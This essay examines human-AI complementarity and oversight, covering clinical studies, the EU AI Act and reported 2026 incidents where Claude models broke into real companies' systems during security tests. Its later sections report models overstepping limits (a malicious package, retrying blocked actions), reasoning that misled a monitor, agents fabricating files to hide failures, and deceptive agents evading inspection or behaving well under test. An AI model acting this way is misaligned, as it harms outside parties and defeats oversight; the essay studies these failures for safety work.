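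On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but significantly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. For example, if a person scores 70 alone, an AI scores 90 alone and the pair scores 80, the AI has helped the person but would have done better without them. A company that compares its staff's performance before and after buying an AI tool will see only the improvement.

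MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short in making decisions but showed more promise in creative work. They were also more likely to succeed when people already outperformed the AI. This may be because a person who is better at the task can better judge which of the AI's suggestions to keep. In creative work, people may also be able to use part of what the AI produces rather than accept or reject all of it.

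The AI in these experiments is more than three years old, so the average can't be applied to current systems. If the pattern still holds, better AI will make complementarity harder to achieve in decision tasks, because people will outperform the AI on fewer of them.

### Why complementarity remains difficult

Recent researchers still treat complementarity as an unsolved problem. Byun and Wilder (2026) write in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that decision makers routinely miss the possible gains even when a model gives them useful information.

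Some of the difficulty also occurs in groups without AI. Chen and colleagues cite classic studies in which groups focused on information all members had and neglected facts only one member knew. Successful teams develop what psychologists call transactive memory, a shared understanding of who knows what. For example, a software developer learns which colleague to ask about the database. Users find it harder to build such an understanding of an AI system, whose strengths and weaknesses may be unlike any colleague's.

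Chen and colleagues also object that earlier work on complementarity considers only one decision at a time. They propose judging each step in the light of everything that came before it. In simplified notation, a pair is complementary at a given step if

*r*(person and AI) > max[*r*(person alone), *r*(AI alone)]

where *r* is the value of the result, given the history of the interaction. The aim is then to maximise the total over the whole interaction. A developer may rely on a coding assistant until it makes a mistake, check everything for a while, and then relax again. An answer that pleases the developer now may encourage too much reliance later, while an admission of uncertainty may be unwelcome but improve the finished program.

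This paper argues for a new kind of experiment but does not report results from one. It grew out of a September 2025 workshop with 70 participants from 43 institutions. They most often named the lack of theory about how people and AI interact as the barrier to progress.

Gonzalez and colleagues offer a framework to fill part of that gap. Their abstract lists five design principles: define goals and constraints, divide the roles, direct attention and questioning, build a base of shared knowledge, and keep training and evaluating the team. These are proposals, and the nurse experiment suggests a difficulty with dividing the roles. Nurses who judged the easy cases well alone could judge them less well after seeing a misleading prediction, so a designer who assigned them those cases would have to test the division with the AI's output on the screen.

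### Breast screening in Sweden

Evidence from real clinical work is scarcer than evidence from experiments like these. A 2026 review, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, found 13 reports that met its criteria, and only two of them evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. Breast screening has much better evidence, from a large randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its full results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

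In the trial's standard screening group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. The system thus helped determine how much human attention each scan received, in addition to giving advice about it. In January 2026, the medical outlet ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

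According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference. AI did not increase false alarms, since screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

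The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This 12 per cent difference was not statistically significant, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

These rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Together with the detection percentages, they imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the interval between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial shows clearly that AI-supported screening finds more cancers with less reading, but it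 will take longer to establish how much this improves women's health.

### What the different designs can show

The findings of the Swedish trial and the nurse experiment are compatible. In the trial, the AI made mistakes as often as it would in ordinary screening, so the results estimate the average effect of changing the whole screening arrangement. They provide less evidence about how a radiologist responds when the AI gives a dangerous cancer a low score. The nurse experiment made bad predictions common enough to study that kind of response, but it therefore cannot estimate the average effect. A hospital needs both kinds of evidence because a tool can improve average results while making its rare mistakes harder to catch.

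The trial also doesn't show why its arrangement succeeded. The radiologists were specialists, high-risk scans had two readers, and even low-risk scans had one. Any of these might have protected the women from the AI's errors. The trial showed that radiologists with AI detected more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, which is half of Woods's criterion. It had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so whether the combination also beat the AI is unknown.

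That missing comparison matters to anyone who uses the joint view to argue that a person should always stay involved in the decision. Measuring performance may show that the combination does best, but it may also show that the person or the machine does better alone. If an AI makes fewer serious errors alone than with a reviewer, that is evidence against including the reviewer.

There can still be good reasons to keep a human reviewer. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as just one indicator of a process's reliability, alongside its past performance and the practices that surround it. A person may also deal with a fault that no test case contained, as pilots do on flights that never enter the accident statistics, and the law may require someone to be responsible. But the nurses' results show that review by a qualified person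 is not enough to catch the AI's mistakes, so an organisation that keeps a reviewer for that purpose has to test whether the reviewer catches them.

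## Human oversight of AI agents as a joint system

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal through many steps without a person specifying each one. For example, an agent asked to fix a software fault may read files, write code, run tests and change its plan along the way. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. Overseeing an agent is harder than the nurses' task of judging a prediction, because the overseer faces a stream of actions, some of them irreversible.

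*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, notes that an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so users have to review how it worked as well as the output itself. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, list four forms of oversight in such work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs and reviewing the work afterwards.

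### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's *Article 14* says providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These rules do not apply yet. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

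Morey, Rayo and Woods, who ran the nursing experiment, object in AI Frontiers that rules like Article 14 require oversight but do not address how AI shapes the overseer's judgement. Article 14's clause on automation bias partly answers them, but an overseer who is aware of the bias can still be swayed by it. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button without finding out whether overseers press the button when they should. The word "effectively" in Article 14 might justify requiring evidence that they do, but the article sets no measure of effectiveness.

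### How supervising an agent can wear down the supervisor

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way agents are now designed impedes human oversight and erodes the skills it requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research to support a recommendation and reports no new experiment.

The user of an agent has two jobs: getting the work done and checking that the agent acts safely. The agent repeatedly asks for permission to continue, and users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also produces plans, reasoning and tool choices faster than anyone can read them. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

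The erosion is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents. People who hand over a task get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging how well the agent does it. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired overseers approve whatever comes with a fluent summary, training will favour fluent summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

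The first half of this argument has better evidence than the second. The support for lasting damage includes users' own reports and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether people catch fewer of the agents' errors after supervising them for a year. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it potential.

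Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, require explicit verification before a consequential action, and group related actions into one review. They could also let the agent act freely within set limits, which saves the user's attention for decisions that need it. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and assign the review to someone who does not benefit from approving the result. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming to score well on what is measured.

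If planted errors resemble the agent's real ones, an employer could use them to estimate the share of errors a reviewer corrects, which is one of the numbers in the joint-accuracy formula. To measure how many correct actions the reviewer wrongly blocks, the employer would also need to include actions known to be sound. Having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's could protect them against the kind of influence the nurses experienced. Lindley and colleagues cite research in which techniques like this reduced over-reliance but added to the user's burden. A reviewer may be able to accept that burden for one diagnosis but not for an agent that takes hundreds of actions in an afternoon.

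### Where the system ends

All these remedies assume that the system to be made safe is larger than the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), specialists in safety-critical engineering, make the same point in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* as a general criticism of AI safety frameworks, the documents in which developers and governments set out how they will manage the risks of advanced AI. One of their main questions is "What is the system?" They argue that complex systems can fail because engineers draw the boundary around the equipment, or in AI around the algorithm, and leave out the people and organisations that deliver the service.

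The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. It certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the same program may be harmless in one setting and lethal in another. Bloomfield and Rushby found that the AI frameworks they examined relied mostly on probing the model for faults and then adjusting it. They concede that the aviation method is hard to copy, since the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where customers will use it. This reason has less force when the developer also arranges the setting, as it does in its own tests.

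### Claude models in outside systems

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during security tests. It disclosed a fourth in September. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an outside company had built exercises in which the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's machine. The model was told in its instructions it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

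The models responded differently to the real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

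Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models do not act as their developers intend. It revised this view in September after a longer investigation. It found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

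The revision rests partly on experiments in which the investigators altered the evidence available to the models and re-ran them from points in the original records. Stronger signs that the internet was real did not much change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

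A joint-system interpretation, which is not Anthropic's finding, considers the briefing, the network and the monitoring as well as the models' behaviour. The briefing contained a false statement about the network and set no limits on where the model could search. Neither company had checked the network well enough to find the open connection. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turn, and nobody stepped in. Like a crew in an automation surprise, the people in charge misunderstood what the machine could do, and they had passed part of that misunderstanding on to the machine.

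The two readings lead to different repairs. If the fault is in the model, the developer should change its training and test for biased reasoning before release. If the fault is in the whole arrangement, the people running a test should check the isolation before each run, state the scope, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and use a live monitor that can stop the run and alert a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports work on both. It recommends wording limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact, which may be false.

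Neither reading is enough on its own. A sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models' faults. But in a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. A wrong belief about the connection can't explain that case. The experiments with altered evidence suggest that a better briefing would have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

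The joint reading is most useful for the monitoring, because the model's behaviour affected how well the monitor worked. When Anthropic later tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions without the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could read that reasoning, which described the setting as simulated. The algorithm's predictions had misled the nurses in a similar way. Human reviewers can also weaken a monitor. Anthropic found that, during training, staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms, which left those exercises in use for longer.

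### What a machine team player would need

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), written long before such agents existed, sets out four basic things people need from one another to work together and examines what it would take for a machine to provide them. The participants must enter into a *Basic Compact*, an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and to give notice if they drop out. They must be able to predict one another's actions, and to redirect those actions as conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. For example, in an army exercise the researchers observed, a commander could not tell whether an officer had noticed a change on a shared display, so he called the officer to make sure.

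A machine's common ground with its users depends on its observability, which is how well they can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named observability and directability as the two characteristics that designers must build in from the start.

Today's agents come closest to being directable, since a user can give one new instructions in ordinary language, interrupt it or limit what it may do. But they do not always respond to direction. When Anthropic re-ran the incidents with a filter that blocks dangerous actions, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

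Predictability is weaker. Klein and colleagues warned that making agents more adaptable might make them less predictable. When the research model that had stopped of its own accord was restarted from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5.5 per cent of re-runs. A supervisor who had seen only the original run would have badly misjudged what the model would do next time.

Observability has improved in one respect, because an agent can produce pages of explanation where a cockpit display offered a short label. But the explanation may not reflect what produced the action. Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5's internal workings found weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

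Agents often skip the work of establishing common ground. In conversation, people check that they have understood each other and repair misunderstandings. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which language models did this less than people and seemed to presume common ground rather than build it. Giving the agent more documents does not solve the problem, because the files can still contain an old plan after the team's priorities have changed.

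Klein and colleagues thought that no machine then existing or foreseeable could fully enter into a Basic Compact. Current agents can state the shared goal and report that they are unable to continue, but they don't do so dependably. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for instance by fabricating files. People also have obligations under the compact. In the fourth Anthropic incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that case in depth, but an exercise with no way to stop prevents an agent from dropping out properly.

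### Partner or instrument

Wei Xu, a psychologist at Zhejiang University in China, has built on Hollnagel and Woods's idea to propose a *human-AI joint cognitive system*. In *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors treat the person and the AI as cognitive agents of equal standing, each of which perceives the situation, interprets it and predicts what will happen. The two share awareness, trust, decisions and control. Trust runs both ways, so the AI may also use signs of the person's condition and performance to estimate how far to rely on them. People still lead and have the final say.

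Woods's 1985 design was less symmetrical than Xu's, with the person in charge and the machine informing and criticising. Xu's account suits agents better, since an agent that writes and runs its own code does more than inform someone. But Xu's design makes it harder for people to keep the final say. If the AI has done the perceiving, interpreting and planning, the person may have little independent basis for overruling it, which is the responsibility-authority double bind again. The designer would have to show that people can overrule the AI in practice.

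Xu's group has applied the framework to cars and cockpits. Gao and colleagues report that, in one driving study, improving mutual understanding between the driver and the vehicle's AI helped drivers adjust their trust as conditions changed. The display showed what the vehicle perceived and predicted. This is good evidence for observability, which Woods also wanted, but it does not show that thinking of the AI as a partner adds anything. The group calls for large, long-running studies to test its models.

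### Responsibility, teammates and shared purpose

Researchers can study people and machines as one unit and still assign responsibility to individual participants. If responsibility were assigned only to "the system", each participant could blame another for a failure. In the joint reading of the Anthropic incidents, there are specific duties, such as writing the scope, checking the network and watching the run, and each can have an owner. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone, although a partner had built the test environment.

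That was Anthropic's choice, however, and the joint view has no rule for who should be accountable when companies disagree. The law does not fully settle this either. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe how responsibility for reducing automation bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. Holding the user responsible would be clear, but the user often can't change the design, the workload or the training. A joint analysis can at least show who could have changed each of them.

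*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) would widen the analysis further. It argues that the quality of oversight depends on relations among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people affected by the decisions. For example, a risk score presented with confidence may discourage professionals from asking for a colleague's opinion, and those conversations are how they develop the expertise to challenge the score. The essay is theoretical, but the Anthropic incidents fit its argument well. The misunderstanding about internet access was between two companies, so a study of one model and one overseer would have missed it.

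Other critics object to the word "team". A teammate understands the point of the work and has a stake in it, and calling software a teammate may lead people to trust it too much. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, acknowledges the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's concern that the metaphor could lead developers to build systems people can't control. Xu responds by insisting on human leadership, but this is a rule for designers and doesn't make the metaphor more accurate.

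Designers can hold an AI agent to the requirements for a "team player" without calling it one. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs the skills of working with people, and a designer can accept this without attributing loyalty to a machine. Klein and colleagues claimed only that agents might eventually be team members in the way that a young child or a novice can be, taking events literally and missing much of the nuance. Today's models handle language far better than that, but they can still fail to signal trouble. It is safest to treat "team player" as a list of things to test for, because the term is misleading as a description of what agents already are.

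The most serious objection is that the Basic Compact presumes some alignment of goals, and a misaligned model might not share its users' goals at all. It could appear cooperative while hiding harmful actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe how an agent that can predict what an overseer will not inspect could choose its plans and explanations accordingly. The Anthropic models pursued their assigned task recklessly but did not try to hide what they were doing, so the incidents provide little evidence of how a joint arrangement would cope with deliberate deception.

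The objection applies to only part of the framework. Hollnagel and Woods's definition of a joint cognitive system doesn't require a shared purpose, so an analyst can study a guard and a prisoner as one system. Some of the proposed safeguards also don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Klein and colleagues describe policies that limit an agent's actions whether or not it consents. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are separate, simpler mechanisms that keep a system within safe bounds even when nobody fully understands its main component.

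Remedies that rely on the agent's own account of itself, such as explanations, warnings and requests for help, are less useful if the agent is deceptive, because it could use them to steer its overseer. Joint testing would also be less reliable. It assumes that the errors people meet in a test resemble those they will meet at work, and a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would break that assumption. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and the investigators could not be sure how the same models would behave in a real setting. If a developer can't rule out that an agent has a hidden purpose, the overseer therefore needs evidence from outside the agent, such as records of its actions that it cannot alter, and limits that hold whether or not it cooperates.
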